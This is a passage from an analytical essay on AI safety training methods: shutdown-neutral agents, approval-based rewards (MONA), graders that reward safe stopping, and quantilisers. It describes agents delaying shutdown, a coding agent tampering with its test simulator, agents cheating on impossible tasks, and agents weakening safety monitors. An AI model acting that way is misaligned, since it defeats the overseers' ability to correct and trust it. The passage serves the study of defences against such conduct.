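Thorstad objects that such agents can be far less useful than the second measure suggests. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a longer one, reached by pressing a button, offers two. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets two coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer game offers 100 coins, the averages are 100 and 50.5. Both agents score perfectly on usefulness, because the measure compares each game only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected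 coins come closer to what people normally mean by useful.

Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax, and argues that whether to accept it depends on how much agents would otherwise resist shutdown. In the tests of ordinary coding work, several current models obeyed nearly every shutdown order they could verify, so accepting the loss would make them little safer. The safety gain might be much larger for a system that could defeat human attempts to shut it down.

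A perfectly neutral agent also delays its own shutdown in half of the games, because in these games it gives up nothing by doing so. The hope is that an agent with no preference about how long it runs would not resist people when resisting takes effort or risk, as it usually does in practice. Neither score directly measures whether this is true. Even if neutrality works, it addresses only premise 4, and the agent can still take a harmful shortcut in whatever time it has.

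### Rewarding approved steps

The next proposal changes what training reinforces. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows from it, so it can teach an agent a trick that pays off many steps later. In the method that *MONA* (2025) describes, each step earns only

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The agent can still act with the future in mind, but the foresight comes from the overseer and not from trying out what works.

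The coding agent that maintains the grid's software can either repair the code or tamper with the simulator that later tests it. Suppose that passing the tests is worth 8 points after a repair and 10 after tampering. Ordinary training favours tampering. With approval, the first step gets no credit for the later 10. If the overseer gives 2 points for a repair and 0 for the change to the simulator, because they don't understand what it does, the agent learns to repair. The overseer therefore only has to withhold approval from steps whose value they can't see, even if they don't recognise the trick. Gathering resources and avoiding shutdown also bring most of their benefits later, so the method weakens the training incentive behind premises 3 and 4.

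The system can still cheat within a single step, for instance by making a bad change look like a repair. *MONA* presents this as a good trade-off because such cheating is easier to deal with. That seems right as long as the overseer can judge each step. But a more capable system may take steps that no overseer can judge, and some of those will get approval they don't deserve. The system also gets no reward for an excellent first step if the overseer fails to recognise it as one.

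### Rewarding a safe stop

Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had impossible tasks and no acceptable way to stop. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping safely. The company is also building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to keep to their original permissions after finding exposed credentials.

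Rewarding an agent for stopping could help prevent cheating. Suppose success is worth 1, failure 0, and cheating works one time in five. If stopping earns nothing, cheating is better by 0.2. If correctly reporting a broken task earns 0.5, and the agent is 90% sure that its task is broken, stopping is worth 0.45. Cheating is then better only if it works more than 45% of the time. This change repairs premise 1 by closing one gap in the goal, and it leaves the agent as capable as before.

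However, the grader must be able to distinguish broken tasks from hard ones. Otherwise, an agent with a 40% chance of solving a sound task does better by calling it broken and collecting a reward of 0.5. ExploitGym could only estimate how many of its tasks were impossible. Developers can avoid this problem by breaking some tasks on purpose, though an agent may learn to recognise only that kind of breakage.

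OpenAI's account does not report any measured effect of the new graders. The best evidence that giving models a legitimate way to stop helps comes from the experiment in which models labelled other models' refusals. The labelling models gave wrong labels much less often when they could openly decline. The experiment changed the task, not the training, so it doesn't show how well a trained habit of stopping would carry over to new situations. Two of OpenAI's agents weakened safety monitors in October, after the announcement, but it is unclear how much of the new training they had received.

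### The price of staying close to known behaviour

Quantilisers and approval both keep a system close to what people already do or understand, and side-effect penalties keep it close to doing nothing. Marklund and colleagues point out that the promise of superintelligence lies in doing what humans don't know how to do, and that this relies on rewarding outcomes. They consider that kind of objective safe only in a system of limited capability.

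A quantiliser can make any action, good or bad, at most 1/q times as likely as it is among ordinary plans. If a research plan that would cure a disease turns up once in a billion ordinary plans, a quantiliser with q = 1% has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of finding it on each attempt. For an even chance, q would have to be two in a billion or less. The upper bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe would then be at least 500, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1.

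How much this limit matters depends on the work. The electricity company mostly wants what its best engineers already do, but faster and without lapses, so a system confined to that would give it nearly everything it asked for. A laboratory looking for a cure that no chemist has found would, under the same limit, lose much of its reason for building the system.
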